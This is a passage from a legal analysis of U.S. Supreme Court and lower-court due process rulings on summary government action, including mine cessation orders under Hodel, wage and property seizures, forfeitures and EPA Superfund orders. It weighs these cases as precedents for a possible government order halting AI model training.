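The suspensions in the cases from *Love* to *Homar* each affected one person. *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Association* (1981) concerned a federal law that let an inspector shut down a coal mine immediately, before any hearing. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law without dissent. Of the Court's decisions on summary action, this one is the closest to an order halting AI training, because it involved officials stopping an industrial activity to prevent harm that might follow if it continued.

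### What an inspector may order

In 1972 a dam holding back coal-mine waste collapsed near Buffalo Creek, West Virginia. The flood killed 124 people and left 4,000 homeless. Congress wanted officials to be able to prevent such disasters, so the Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977 let them issue immediate cessation orders, which stop all or part of a mine at once. The Act created the Office of Surface Mining Reclamation and Enforcement (OSM) in the Interior Department to enforce the law.

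The Act is now part of the *Mineral Lands and Mining* title of the U.S. Code. It lets the Secretary of the Interior or an authorized representative, in practice an OSM inspector, issue the order. The official must order an immediate stop when a federal inspection finds a condition, practice or violation that creates an imminent danger to public health or safety, or that is causing or can reasonably be expected to cause significant, imminent environmental harm. The order covers the whole operation or only the part connected with the danger. If stopping work would not end the danger, the Secretary must also tell the operator what else to do.

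A dangerous condition or practice is enough to justify an order, even if the mine has broken no rule. The Supreme Court, however, described the power as if it covered only violations. When OSM learns of a possible violation, it normally notifies the state regulator and gives it ten days to act before inspecting. OSM skips that wait if the informant supplies adequate proof of an imminent danger of significant environmental harm and the state has failed to act.

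If a violation poses no imminent threat, the inspector gives the operator a written notice and a reasonable time, at most ninety days, to correct it. The inspector orders a stop only if the operator fails to correct the violation in that time. Congress thus separated urgent cases from those that could wait, which the state laws in *Fuentes* had not done. The inspector must put every cessation order in writing, sign it, and describe the problem, the remedy and the part of the mine it covers.

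### How the law defines the danger

The Act defines an imminent danger to the public as a condition that could reasonably be expected to cause substantial physical harm to people outside the permit area before anyone can correct it. To decide whether death or serious injury can reasonably be expected in that time, the inspector asks whether a rational person facing the same conditions would refuse to stay exposed to them until they were corrected. The definition does not cover the miners, whom separate safety laws protect.

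The Act did not define significant, imminent environmental harm, so the Interior Department defined it by regulation. Harm meant any adverse impact on land, air or water resources, including plants and animals. It was significant if it was "appreciable and not immediately reparable". It was imminent if it was already happening, or might reasonably be expected to happen within the time an operator would ordinarily get to fix the problem.

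Both definitions depend on whether harm could occur before the problem can be fixed. A slope that might slide a month from now does not pose an imminent danger if the operator can shore it up in a week. This test is more exact than a word like "emergency", which leaves an official to decide how soon the harm must be expected. But the environmental definition sets a much lower threshold of harm, since it covers damage to plants if the damage is appreciable and cannot be repaired immediately.

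### The deadlines

The U.S. Code sets a time limit at nearly every step after an order.

| Step | Limit in the statute |
|---|---|
| Secretary answers the operator's request for temporary relief | 5 days from receiving it |
| Public hearing at or near the mine | 30 days from the operator's actual notice of the order, or the order expires |
| Operator applies for formal review | 30 days from receiving the order |
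| Secretary gives notice of the formal hearing | At least 5 days beforehand |
| Secretary issues a written decision on formal review | 30 days from receiving the application, unless the operator has won temporary relief |
| Operator asks a federal district court to review the decision | 30 days from the decision |

An operator who applies for review on the first day should have the department's final decision within about a month, but one who takes the full thirty days to apply could wait sixty days. Neither the application nor a lawsuit suspends the order.

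The Secretary can grant temporary relief only after a hearing in the area, and only if the operator is substantially likely to win and the relief would not endanger the public or cause significant, imminent environmental harm. A court can grant temporary relief on nearly the same conditions. The Secretary must answer a request for relief within five days but can refuse it without a hearing. The first hearing an operator is guaranteed is therefore the public one near the mine, which may come as late as the thirtieth day.

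That hearing is informal. An OSM representative conducts it, takes oral or written arguments, and must affirm, modify or vacate the order within five days, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Federal Enforcement*. Formal review is more independent because an administrative law judge from the Interior Department's Office of Hearings and Appeals presides, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Specific Rules Applicable to Hearings and Appeals Concerning Surface Coal Mining*. The district court then works from the department's record and must accept any finding that substantial evidence supports.

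The thirty-day expiry gives the government a reason to hold the hearing on time. In *Barchi*, the trainer stayed suspended however long New York took, whereas a mine can reopen if OSM does not hold a hearing within the thirty days. Current regulations weaken this protection, because if OSM warns an operator in writing and he does not ask for a hearing within thirty days, he waives it and the order stays in force.

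### Judge Williams and the Virginia mines

In October 1978 an association of Virginia coal producers, sixty-three of its members and four landowners sued to block the Act. Judge Williams (1979), in *Virginia Surface Mining and Reclamation Association, Inc. v. Andrus*, temporarily stopped the government from enforcing most of it. By then inspectors had issued thirty-five cessation orders. According to the judge, these orders had closed some companies for good, even though later hearings cleared the companies.

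The government compared the orders with the seizures in *Phillips*, *Ewing* and *Calero-Toledo*. Williams replied that the Treasury can refund a tax with interest, and that a yacht company can rent another boat. While a mine is idle, its machinery rusts, payments to creditors continue and water collects. Even a five-day stop might therefore close a mine for months or permanently.

He ruled in January 1980, after a thirteen-day trial. Williams (1980), in *Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Ass'n v. Andrus*, described three cases that he found shocking:

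- Inspectors issued three orders to the Paramount Mining Corporation for environmental harm. Hearings took place within twelve days, and officials vacated the orders almost entirely. Meanwhile, thirty feet of rainwater had filled the pits and cost the company $160,000 worth of coal. It also spent $15,000 on engineers and lawyers.
- An inspector shut the Pittston Coal Company's Moss #3 plant because he thought a dam holding coal waste was an imminent hazard. Five hundred men were out of work for two days, until he returned and admitted that he had no valid reason for the order.
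- The Black Creek Mining Company received a violation notice and a $1,400 penalty, not a cessation order, for dumping rock in the wrong place. It had nowhere else to put the rock, so it stopped work. Five months later it won its appeal, but by then the mine had been shut so long that the company could not keep up payments on its equipment, which creditors repossessed.

Williams conceded that the statutory definitions appeared well designed, but he thought they left the decision to each inspector's judgment. He also pointed to the penalties. A cessation order automatically brought a civil penalty of up to $5,000, which the government could charge again for each day the violation continued, so an operator might owe $150,000 before any hearing. An operator who kept mining could go to prison for up to a year and, like the beef sellers in *Yakus*, could not safely test the order by disobeying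 it.

The judge then applied the Mathews test. Small mines ran on credit and thin margins, and halting one for a day might ruin it. Against this, he saw no reason why the government could not bring its case to a judge on two hours' notice. He wrote that his own district had the heaviest weighted caseload per judge in the country and could still hear urgent matters within a few hours.

The district judge barred immediate orders without a prior hearing until Congress supplied more objective criteria. Even then, the Secretary would have to answer requests for temporary relief within twenty-four hours, because a mine might not survive a five-day wait. Later that month he explained that OSM could still issue orders after a timely hearing and stop operators who had missed a deadline for correcting a violation.

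### Stopping work and seizing property

Other judges had reached the opposite result. A federal court in Washington upheld the cessation procedure in 1978, before there was much evidence of how inspectors used it. In June 1980, in *Concerned Citizens of Appalachia, Inc. v. Andrus*, Taylor (1980) dismissed a similar suit over mines in Tennessee and called the plaintiffs' likelihood of success "nonexistent".

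Taylor distinguished *Fuentes* because in that case a sheriff had physically taken the goods. Under the mining law, the government "simply orders coal mine operators to cease activity" that seems dangerous, without taking control of anything. He also thought the law defined danger very specifically. He thought due process required only notice and a hearing, either before the order or shortly after it, and that the thirty-day rule met this requirement.

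The distinction has some merit, because an owner who keeps possession can look after the property, and an order to stop is easier to reverse than the destruction of a barrel of poultry. Current regulations also require reclamation and protective work to continue during a stoppage. But Paramount kept possession of its pits and still lost the coal in them. A coal mine is valuable because of the right to dig coal, and the order takes that right away for as long as it lasts. The Supreme Court has also held that due process protects drivers whose licenses a state suspends, although a suspension takes no physical object that matters.

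The U.S. Supreme Court did not adopt Taylor's reasoning. Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for eight justices in *Hodel*, began from the ordinary rule that a hearing must come first and asked whether the orders fell under an emergency exception. If an order to stop work deprived the operator of nothing, he would not have needed an exception.

### Why the Supreme Court reversed

Marshall found that the orders came within the exception. He wrote that Congress had responded to mining disasters, and that protecting public health and safety is a paramount interest that justifies summary action. Cessation orders applied where swift action was necessary, which he called precisely the kind of emergency the Court had recognized in *Ewing* and *Cold Storage*. He cited neither *Mathews* nor *Fuentes* in this part of the opinion, although his phrase "risk of erroneous deprivation" echoes *Mathews*.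 Justice Stewart, who had written *Fuentes*, joined him without comment.

Marshall disagreed with Williams and thought the criteria in the Act and the regulations were specific enough to control officials. If anything, he thought them more specific than those in other laws that had survived such challenges. The law in *Ewing* covered labels that would mislead buyers "in a material respect", and the one in *Fahey* covered managers who were "unsafe or unfit". A federal appeals court had also upheld a power to act in any air-safety emergency "requiring immediate action".

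This comparison shows that the Court had accepted vaguer standards, but it does not answer Williams's concern that two inspectors could reach different decisions about the same hillside. The better defense of the criteria is that a reviewer can check whether an inspector applied them correctly. An administrative law judge can ask whether anyone lived below the dam, how long the repair would have taken, and whether the harm would have come first. An inspector who expects those questions has a reason to consider them before issuing an order.

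The defense is weaker for orders based on environmental harm. All three Paramount orders rested on that ground, which has a lower threshold. Marshall mentioned the environment, but the disasters and precedents he relied on mostly concerned human life and health. *Hodel* therefore most strongly supports orders that protect people from physical injury.

He also restored the five-day limit. He wrote that it was a maximum and that nothing showed the Secretary would use all of it. The companies had not proved that the wait had harmed any of them or was generally unreasonable, and nobody had offered evidence that a quicker answer was feasible. Without such evidence, Williams had replaced Congress's choice with his own. A company that wants a court to shorten a deadline therefore needs to show how much each day of waiting would harm it and how quickly the agency could realistically respond.

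Marshall did not answer Williams's suggestion of a hearing on two hours' notice. In the Pittston case, the inspector was worried about a dam holding coal waste, the kind of structure that had failed at Buffalo Creek. A hearing that afternoon might have exposed his mistake and kept five hundred men from losing two days' work. But if he had been right, waiting for the hearing would have left people in the dam's path for a few more hours. For much of the environmental harm the Act covers, though, a few hours would hardly matter, so skipping even a short hearing is harder to justify.

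### Three mistaken orders

Marshall discussed only the three Paramount orders, not Pittston's or the notice that closed Black Creek. He denied that those three orders showed a defect in the Act. Since operators had succeeded in getting them overturned, he wrote, they demonstrated "the efficacy of the review procedures". He added that some mistakes occur in any regulatory program, and he quoted *Ewing* on the adequacy of a later hearing.

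That is a fair answer if review comes in time to prevent most of the loss. Paramount had its hearings within twelve days, faster than the law required, but still lost the coal. The Act allows the Secretary or a court to make the losing side pay the winner's legal and other expenses, so the company could perhaps have recovered its $15,000, but it provides no compensation for flooded pits. Marshall cited *Cold Storage* without asking whether a mine operator had a right to sue comparable to the owner's in that case.

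Neither court worked out how often inspectors were wrong. If the Paramount and Pittston orders were among the thirty-five that Williams counted in February 1979, inspectors had wrongly issued more than a tenth of those orders. This rate is rough, because it comes from a small number of orders in the program's first months, but it would have been worth discussing.

The mistakes mattered little because Marshall treated the suit as a facial challenge. Quoting *Yakus*, he asked "whether the statutory procedure itself is incapable of affording due process", not whether an inspector should have issued a particular order. Williams had thought he was judging the Act as inspectors applied it, and gave this as the reason he could disagree with the court in Washington. But he barred nearly all immediate orders against every operator in the case, a remedy better suited to a defect in the law than to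 a mistake about one mine. A ruling limited to Paramount would have been harder to reverse.

Operators could therefore still challenge individual orders by arguing that an inspector had no basis for stopping a mine, or that the agency had denied them the prompt hearing on which Marshall relied. Marshall wrote in a footnote that a "pattern of abuse and arbitrary action" might change the result. He found that three overturned orders fell far short of such a pattern, but did not say how many would be enough. The Court also declined to decide whether the civil penalties were constitutional, because none of the companies claimed to have received one.

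### Criteria and orders after Hodel

The Environmental Law Reporter's *High Court Pens Sweeping Endorsement of Surface Mining Law* (1981), a commentary on the decision, predicted that later due process arguments against the Act would rarely succeed. The Office of Surface Mining Reclamation and Enforcement's *Surface Coal Mining and Reclamation; Interim and Permanent Program Regulations* (1982) gave operators a new one to make. It overrode a 1980 ruling by an Interior Department appeals board, in a case about the Claypool Construction Company, that mining without a permit did not by itself show significant, imminent environmental harm. The new rule counts unpermitted mining as such harm, with narrow exceptions, and requires an inspector who finds it to order a stop.

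OSM argued that an operator without a permit has usually not studied what lies underground, and that an inspector often cannot see it either. By the time the mine breaks into an aquifer or releases toxic water from old workings, the damage may be irreparable. Critics objected that the agency could now close a mine without a hearing on whether the mine needed a permit. The agency promised to wait until it had resolved any question about its jurisdiction.

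The rule, which is still in force, makes the inspector's decision more objective because anyone can check whether a mine has a permit. But the inspector no longer has to decide whether the particular mine is about to do harm. Marshall had relied on the department's regulations as well as the Act, and an agency that can rewrite its own definition of an emergency can extend it to situations that aren't urgent. A court could accept such a rule more easily if the agency showed, as OSM tried to, that the category of activity it covers is dangerous as a whole.

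The critics' worry about jurisdiction was realistic. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Jaward Corp. v. Watt* (1983) summarizes a dispute over the Act's exemption for mines under two acres. The federal court in western Virginia, where Williams had sat in the earlier case, temporarily barred cessation orders against certain small mines. It thought OSM's rules interpreting the exemption were probably invalid. It also held that it could decide whether the order against Jaward violated due process, even if it lacked power to hear challenges to nationwide regulations.

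*Jaward* is weak authority. The ruling was temporary, and Circuit Judge Hall later noted that the Secretary had appealed injunctions against cessation orders at some Virginia mines. Still, the court's view that it could examine a single order is consistent with *Hodel*, in which Marshall had ruled only on the procedure as Congress wrote it.

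## Cases in which the Supreme Court required a hearing first

The government usually won the cases on food, mines and suspended licenses, and New York lost to Barchi only because the hearing after his suspension might come too late. In other cases from the same decades, the Supreme Court required a hearing first, however good the later one was. These were *Fuentes* and cases about frozen wages, welfare, a driver's license, two public jobs and two houses.

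### Wages, welfare and a license

In *Sniadach* (1969), a finance company claimed that Christine Sniadach, who lived in Wisconsin, had not repaid a loan. State law let the company's lawyer obtain a summons that froze half her wages before any judge had looked at the claim. She would get the money if she won the lawsuit, but she had to live without it until then. The Court struck the procedure down because it thought the wait could ruin a family living on weekly wages. The company had no special reason to hurry, because it could sue Sniadach in Wisconsin in the ordinary way. The Court described wages as a special kind of property, but in *Fuentes* Stewart did not accept that the ruling was limited to such property.

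*Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) required more of the government. New York City gave welfare recipients notice and let them object in writing before it cut them off, but they could not appear in person until afterwards. Justice Brennan's opinion held that they were entitled to an oral hearing first, at which they could question witnesses. An eligible person who loses welfare may have nothing to live on while trying to correct the mistake. Many recipients could not argue well on paper, and the dispute might depend on whether someone was telling the truth. This is still an unusual amount of procedure. As of *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985), it was the only case in which the Court had required a full evidentiary hearing before the government acted.

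In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), a child had ridden her bicycle into the side of a Georgia clergyman's car, and her parents claimed damages. Georgia suspended the licenses of uninsured drivers who did not post security for such claims. Fault mattered under Georgia's own law, because a driver could keep his license if a court cleared him, but the state's hearing excluded that question, the only one on which the clergyman could have won. The Supreme Court required the state to inquire into fault before suspending his license, though the inquiry could be limited and did not have to be a trial.

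### A security guard and a bus mechanic

The Cleveland Board of Education hired James Loudermill as a security guard in 1979, after he stated on his application that he had no felony convictions. Eleven months later the Board found a 1968 conviction for grand larceny and dismissed him by letter for dishonesty, without asking him about it. He later explained that he had thought the offense was a misdemeanor, which was plausible, since his sentence had been a fine and a suspended six months. In the companion case, another Ohio school board had fired Richard Donnelly, a bus mechanic, for failing an eye test that concerned driving school buses rather than repairing them.

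Ohio let the boards dismiss such employees only for cause, so their jobs were property. It gave them a hearing after dismissal. A referee recommended reinstating Loudermill, but the civil service commission upheld his dismissal more than eight months after his dismissal letter. Donnelly got his job back after almost a year, without back pay.

Justice White, who had dissented in *Fuentes*, wrote for the Court that both men should have had a chance to respond before losing their jobs. He applied the *Mathews* factors. Losing a livelihood is serious, and dismissals often involve disputed facts. Even when the facts are clear, an employer who hears the explanation may decide not to dismiss. The boards would have lost little by listening, since the employees would have kept working in the meantime. White also raised the option of paid suspension, which would remove any hazard without the employee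 losing pay over a possible mistake. The appeals court later relied on this option in *Homar*.

The hearing could be short, serving as "an initial check against mistaken decisions". An employee needs notice of the charges, an explanation of the evidence and a chance to give his side. White accepted a short hearing because Ohio provided a full one later. In a footnote, he cited *Ewing* and *Cold Storage* as cases in which a later hearing is enough, so he did not mean to change those rulings.

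The boards in *Loudermill* had argued that the Ohio statute created the job protection and the dismissal procedure together, so employees had to accept both. The Court rejected this argument. A legislature may decide whether to create a property interest, but the Constitution determines what procedure must precede its loss. This is hard to reconcile with Jackson's view in *Fahey* that a savings association could not keep its federal charter while attacking the conditions attached to it. If Congress created a license to train large AI models and provided in the same law for revoking it without a hearing, a developer would cite *Loudermill* and the government would cite *Fahey*. The developer would have the stronger argument, because *Loudermill* is the later case and the Court addressed the issue directly there.

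Justice Marshall would have required a fuller hearing before an employee's pay stopped. He pointed out that an employer has a reason to finish the case quickly only if it must keep paying the employee until the case ends. The majority's treatment of delay gives his point some support. The majority rejected Loudermill's claim that nine months was too long to wait for a decision, because he had alleged nothing except the length of the wait.

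Justice Rehnquist, the only justice to vote against the employees altogether, thought the Court's balancing was unprincipled. He noted that in *Mathews* the Court had played down the loss of benefits because the claimant could turn to welfare, but it did not mention welfare when a guard lost his wages. He suspected that the Court sometimes weighed with "a thumb on the scale". His criticism has some merit, but the results are closer than he allowed, because Loudermill won roughly the same process that Eldridge had already received.

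### A lawsuit over a fight

*Connecticut v. Doehr* (1991) concerned a less drastic measure. In March 1988 John DiGiovanni, who was about to sue Brian Doehr for assault, asked a Connecticut court to attach Doehr's home for $75,000, meaning to place a legal claim on it so that it would be available to pay any judgment. The suit had nothing to do with the house. DiGiovanni supported his request with five one-sentence paragraphs, which said that Doehr had assaulted him and broken his wrist and that in his opinion there was probable cause. A judge approved the attachment two days later. Doehr had not yet received the complaint in the lawsuit, and he learned of the attachment only after the sheriff had carried it out.

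All nine justices agreed that this violated due process. Doehr could keep living in the house, but an attachment makes a house hard to sell or borrow against and can put an existing mortgage into technical default. White wrote that even a temporary or partial impairment of property rights deserves protection. This undercuts Judge Taylor's suggestion, in the Tennessee mining case, that an order matters less if the government doesn't take control of anything.

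The risk of error was high because the judge had only one man's account of a fight. Unlike most debts, a fistfight leaves no documents, and White doubted that even a detailed affidavit would have helped. Connecticut offered a prompt hearing afterwards and double damages for suits brought without probable cause, but White wrote that a later hearing would not cure the temporary loss that an earlier one might have prevented.

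The attachment was also not urgent, because DiGiovanni had not alleged that Doehr was about to sell the house or put it out of reach. The main limit on the decision is that the hearing could have waited if he had made a properly supported claim of that kind. According to the opinion, as reproduced on FindLaw, only Connecticut, Rhode Island and Washington allowed attachments with neither a prior hearing nor some heightened threat to the plaintiff's interests.

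Four of the justices would also have required a bond, money the plaintiff puts up to cover the owner's losses if the attachment turns out to be wrong. They thought a bond was most necessary when a real emergency justifies acting on one side's word, because the owner then has no other protection until the later hearing. No majority adopted this view. The four justices' argument resembles Peckham's reasoning in *Cold Storage*, where the owner's right to be paid for a mistake helped to justify acting first.

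### Four years after the search

The most important of these decisions for government seizures is *United States v. James Daniel Good Real Property* (1993), which required notice and a hearing before the government could take a house. In January 1985, police in Hawaii searched James Daniel Good's home and found about 89 pounds of marijuana, hashish oil and drug equipment. About six months later, he pleaded guilty to a state drug offense. He received a year in jail and five years' probation, and forfeited $3,187 in cash.

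In August 1989 the federal government sued to forfeit the house and its four acres under a law covering real estate used in serious drug crimes. Ten days later a magistrate judge, hearing only the government's side, found probable cause and issued a warrant. The government seized the property on August 21. Good was renting it out for $900 a month. The government let his tenants stay but told them to pay their rent to the U.S. Marshal.

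The government argued that the warrant was all the process Good was due, because the Fourth Amendment sets the rules for seizures. Justice Kennedy disagreed. The government had seized the house to control it as an owner would, not to preserve evidence, so it had to satisfy the due process clause as well. A warrant issued on the government's evidence alone did not replace notice to the owner.

Applying the Mathews factors, Kennedy found that the seizure had taken from Good the right to sell the house, live in it, use it freely or collect the rent, a greater loss than Fuentes's loss of a stove or the cloud on Doehr's title. He considered the risk of error unacceptable because the magistrate had to decide only whether the property had a connection to a drug crime. The law protected owners who had not known of the crime or consented to it, but nobody had to consider that defense before the seizure.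 If the government was wrong, the owner might wait many months to prove it.

The government also stood to profit from the seizure. Kennedy quoted a 1990 memo in which the Attorney General urged federal prosecutors to "increase production" of forfeitures to meet a $470 million budget projection. He reasoned that a neutral hearing matters more when the side that decides to seize property will keep the proceeds.

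### The argument from lesser measures

In weighing the government's interest, Kennedy asked why it needed to seize the house before the hearing. Nobody doubted that it had good reasons to pursue drug crime or even to take the house eventually. In *Calero-Toledo*, the government could seize the yacht first because it might otherwise disappear and the court would lose jurisdiction, but land, he wrote, "cannot abscond". For each of the government's three other concerns, he named a measure less intrusive than seizure.

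| What the government feared | What it could have done instead |
|---|---|
| The court would lack power over the property | Post a notice on the property and leave a copy of the court papers with the occupant |
| The owner would sell | Record a notice of the lawsuit (a lis pendens), which warns buyers that the title is in dispute |
| The owner would destroy the buildings | Ask a judge for a restraining order, if there was evidence that this was likely |
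| Someone would use the house for more crimes | Get ordinary search and arrest warrants |

Waiting would have put almost no burden on the government, since the law already required a hearing before the forfeiture became final. The government's policy was to leave occupants in place while a forfeiture case was pending, which suggested that it did not seriously expect them to wreck their homes.

Under the rule Kennedy stated, the government must show that a lis pendens, a restraining order or a bond would not protect its interests in order to establish the exigent circumstances that excuse a prior hearing. An important purpose alone does not meet that burden. The rule covers all real property, not only homes.

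The argument has two limits. First, Kennedy accepted that a judge could issue the restraining order without hearing from the owner, so his alternative to a seizure may itself be summary action, though with a smaller effect and a judge in control. Second, the Court seems readier to insist on a lesser measure when it requires only some paperwork from the government, as these alternatives did. In *Homar*, four years later, the lesser measure was paid leave, and the Court did not require it.

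Kennedy also explained older cases that had allowed the government to seize land for unpaid taxes without a hearing as products of urgency. In 1902, for example, nearly 75 percent of federal revenue came from taxes on liquor, customs and tobacco, and the government could not function without prompt payment. He stressed that the taxpayer in *Phillips* had a prior hearing before the Board of Tax Appeals. His emphasis on that hearing confirms the narrower reading of the case and makes Brandeis's broad language about property less useful to a government lawyer.

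### The four dissenters

Chief Justice Rehnquist objected to the use of *Mathews* and also found the result odd. A judge can order a suspect held before trial by finding probable cause after hearing only the government's side, yet the same finding would no longer allow the government to seize a house. Kennedy answered that an arrest is only the first step in a criminal process with many other safeguards, while Good could expect only a forfeiture hearing at some unscheduled date. Rehnquist also thought *Fuentes* and *Doehr* were irrelevant because private parties had sought those seizures. The government's own financial interest in the forfeiture weakens that distinction.

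Justice O'Connor accepted the *Mathews* framework but thought the government should win on these facts. Good had already been convicted of a drug offense involving the house, the government had a warrant, and nobody had to move out. He lost only rent before the forfeiture, and the Court had allowed officials to seize cash without a prior hearing. A hearing on probable cause would hardly have helped Good, who had pleaded guilty. She also warned that the government would now have to win the whole forfeiture case before seizing the property and would have to rely on state laws of uneven quality in the meantime. She expected more owners to contest forfeitures as well.

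She was probably right about Good himself. Kennedy replied that "Fair procedures are not confined to the innocent", and that the strength of the government's case was a separate question from the legality of the seizure. Powell's focus on cases in general helped Good, whose defense was unusually weak, although it had hurt Eldridge, whose losses were unusually severe.

Justice Thomas was uneasy about how far the forfeiture laws reached and thought the Court had often undervalued traditional rights in land. But he preferred to wait for a case in which the owner was not a convicted drug offender. He also found it hard to believe that the government had needed its revenue more urgently a century earlier than in 1993.

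### Why a hearing had to come first

None of the people who won these cases posed a danger that could not wait for a short hearing. The lack of urgency can't be the whole explanation, since there was no emergency in *Mathews* either. But Eldridge had notice and a chance to reply before his payments stopped, while Sniadach, Loudermill, Doehr and Good had neither. So without urgency, the government must usually offer at least notice and a chance to reply, and other features of the case determine whether it must do more.

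One factor was whether the party seeking the property stood to gain from taking it. A finance company, an assault victim and a Justice Department with a budget target all had a reason to overlook evidence in the owner's favor. Another was whether winning later would repair the loss. A later payment can replace lost money, but it cannot undo a family's missed meals. The Court was also more demanding when the affected person could easily have supplied a missing fact, such as who caused the accident in Georgia or why Loudermill had filled in the form as he did.

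These reasons do not carry equal weight. A prior hearing would have had little to correct in Good's case, and Doehr's loss was modest, yet both won. If either man had been about to put the property out of reach, Kennedy's and White's reasoning would have let the hearing wait, however strong the other reasons were.

### Two borrowed cars

In *Culley v. Marshall* (2024), several of these reasons favored the owners, but the Supreme Court ruled against them. Halima Culley had lent her car to her son, a college student. In February 2019 police in Satsuma, Alabama, stopped him, found marijuana and a loaded handgun, and seized the car. Four days later police in Leesburg found methamphetamine in Lena Sutton's car, which a friend was driving, and seized it. Alabama filed forfeiture suits within two weeks of each seizure. Both women eventually won those suits as innocent owners, but Sutton waited about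 fifteen months for her car and Culley about twenty.

In Culley v. Marshall (2024), two women accepted that the police could seize their cars without a hearing, but argued that Alabama should have held a prompt preliminary hearing on whether it could keep them until the forfeiture trial. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against them by six votes to three. Justice Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that two customs cases from the 1980s had already settled that a timely forfeiture hearing was enough. To decide whether the hearing is timely, a court considers how long the delay was, why it happened, whether the owner asked for a faster hearing and whether the delay harmed the owner. The women were partly responsible for the delays in their cases. Culley, for example, took six months to answer the state's suit and another year to raise her defense.

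Kavanaugh also pointed out that forfeiture laws since 1789 had not provided preliminary hearings. He thought it incongruous to give property more elaborate early protection than people under arrest, who get only a one-sided check on probable cause. Rehnquist had made the same comparison in *Good* but did not persuade the majority.

Justice Sotomayor, dissenting, thought that *Good* supported the opposite conclusion. In many states the police keep the proceeds of forfeited cars, so they have the direct financial stake that troubled Kennedy, and an innocent owner can lose the use of a car for months before a judge considers her defense. Sotomayor wanted the Court to decide only which test applied and let lower courts judge each state's system, since some were much worse than Alabama's, which at least let owners recover a car by posting a bond for double its value.

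Kavanaugh answered that *Good* concerned land, which nobody can move or hide, and did not change the rule for movable property. *Good* therefore still holds for land, and he cited it for the ordinary rule that a hearing must come first. The lesser-measures argument also still stands, because the owners in *Culley* did not contest the seizures themselves. But *Culley* weakened Kennedy's other points as applied to property other than land, because a government's financial stake, an owner's likely innocence and months without the property did not together entitle the owners to a second hearing.

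Justice Gorsuch, joined by Justice Thomas, voted with the majority but doubted that the old practice of seizing first, which grew up around ships, customs and taxes, could justify modern forfeitures in other fields. He wrote that *Mathews* does not govern cases in which the government tries to take private property, and that the usual rule once required a jury trial first. Those two justices and the three dissenters all criticized the money police earn from forfeiture. In a footnote, Justice Kavanaugh limited the decision to preliminary hearings in civil forfeiture cases. It does not decide what notice an owner must get before an agency orders her to stop using property that she keeps. *Good* remains the better precedent for the owner there, provided that a warning would not let her defeat the order.

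## EPA cleanup orders under the Superfund law

The owners in *Good* and *Culley* wanted a hearing that the government had not offered them. General Electric (GE) made a similar complaint about cleanup orders from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The government replied that GE could already get a hearing before it lost any money if it first disobeyed an order. A federal appeals court accepted that argument in 2010.

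### How a cleanup order works

In 1980 Congress passed the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act (CERCLA), which makes the companies responsible for hazardous waste clean it up or pay for the work. Lawyers often call it the Superfund law, after the fund that EPA can use to do the work itself. A company can be liable even if it was not careless, for example because it once owned the site or arranged for waste to be taken there.

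When a site needs work, EPA can negotiate a settlement, clean the site up and sue for the cost, or ask a federal court to order the company to act. Section 106 also lets EPA issue the order itself. Under the U.S. Code's *Abatement actions*, officials must first determine that there "may be an imminent and substantial endangerment" to public health, welfare or the environment. As in the banker's case, *Mallen*, the word "may" makes the test easy to meet.

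EPA issues the order without a hearing before a judge or other neutral official, but the order rarely surprises the companies that receive it. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *General Electric Company v. Lisa Jackson* (2009) describes the usual steps. EPA asks companies for information, notifies those it thinks responsible, takes comments on the cleanup plan, and then negotiates, normally with the companies' lawyers. It generally issues an order only if the talks fail, on average eight years after it identifies the site. Recipients have therefore had several chances to reply, compared with Mrs. Willingham's one, but only to the agency that wants them to pay for the cleanup.

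Section 113(h) bars federal courts from reviewing an order until EPA sues or the company finishes the work and asks for its money back. GE's expert Shahrokh Rouhani estimated what each way of reaching a judge costs a company on average.

| | If the company complies | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|
| When a judge can hear it | After it finishes the work, which takes three years on average, and EPA declines to repay it | When EPA sues, possibly years later |
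| If it wins | It recovers its reasonable costs, with interest | It pays nothing |
| If it loses | It has paid for the cleanup, about $4 million | It pays for the cleanup and perhaps penalties, more than $54 million if the judge imposes the maximum |

By 2010 the maximum fine for refusing a cleanup order was $37,500 a day. Fines could accumulate for up to six years before EPA sued, so in theory they could exceed $80 million. If EPA did the work itself, a court could also award the agency punitive damages of up to three times its costs. A company that had "sufficient cause" to refuse owes neither the fines nor the punitive damages.

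### GE's lawsuit

GE had received at least 68 of these orders and complied with all of them. It was also involved in cleanups at 79 active sites. One was a 200-mile stretch of the Hudson River where two of its factories had discharged polychlorinated biphenyls, industrial chemicals that probably cause cancer. EPA had not yet issued an order for the river but had reserved the right to do so.

GE sued in November 2000 without contesting any particular order. It first argued that CERCLA denied due process on its face, because a company had to either pay for a cleanup or risk ruinous penalties before anyone neutral had heard its case. GE called this a "Hobson's choice". Second, it argued that even if the statute was valid, EPA's pattern of using it violated due process. GE complained, for instance, that the agency issued orders whenever settlement talks failed and left the decision to regional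 staff, some of whom were allegedly trying to meet internal reporting deadlines.

The trial court dismissed General Electric's (GE's) suit because of section 113(h). The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, revived it in *General Electric Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2004). The court read section 113(h) as barring challenges to particular cleanups and orders, but not to the statute itself. GE could therefore challenge the system as a whole, but not the next order it received.

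### Disobedience as a way to get a hearing

When the case returned to the appeals court, a unanimous panel rejected both claims in *General Electric Company v. Lisa Perez Jackson*, in an opinion by Judge Tatel (2010). Everyone agreed that the money a company spends on a cleanup, or loses in fines, is property, but they disagreed about whether the company gets a hearing before losing it. Tatel held that it does, because EPA cannot make a company pay anything without going to court. A company that refuses can wait for EPA to sue and then argue its case before spending anything on the cleanup. The judge decides afresh whether the company is responsible, although the company must prove that it is not. The judge defers more to EPA's choice of cleanup method.

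The recipient of a cleanup order is in a better position than the beef sellers in *Yakus*, who could not contest the price cap at their trial, or a mine operator, who must obey a cessation order at once. A halt order would fit Judge Tatel's reasoning well if it carried no penalty until a judge had upheld it, and then penalized only a developer that had no good reason to refuse.

However, the arrangement is of little use in an emergency, because the waste stays where it is until the court rules. EPA and GE agreed that in true emergencies the agency did not issue these orders and instead cleaned up the site itself. Officials who believed that a training run was about to cause serious harm would want an order that bound the developer immediately, rather than a rule that let it continue until they had won a lawsuit. *General Electric* offers little guidance on whether due process allows such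 an order.

### Penalties that frighten people away from court

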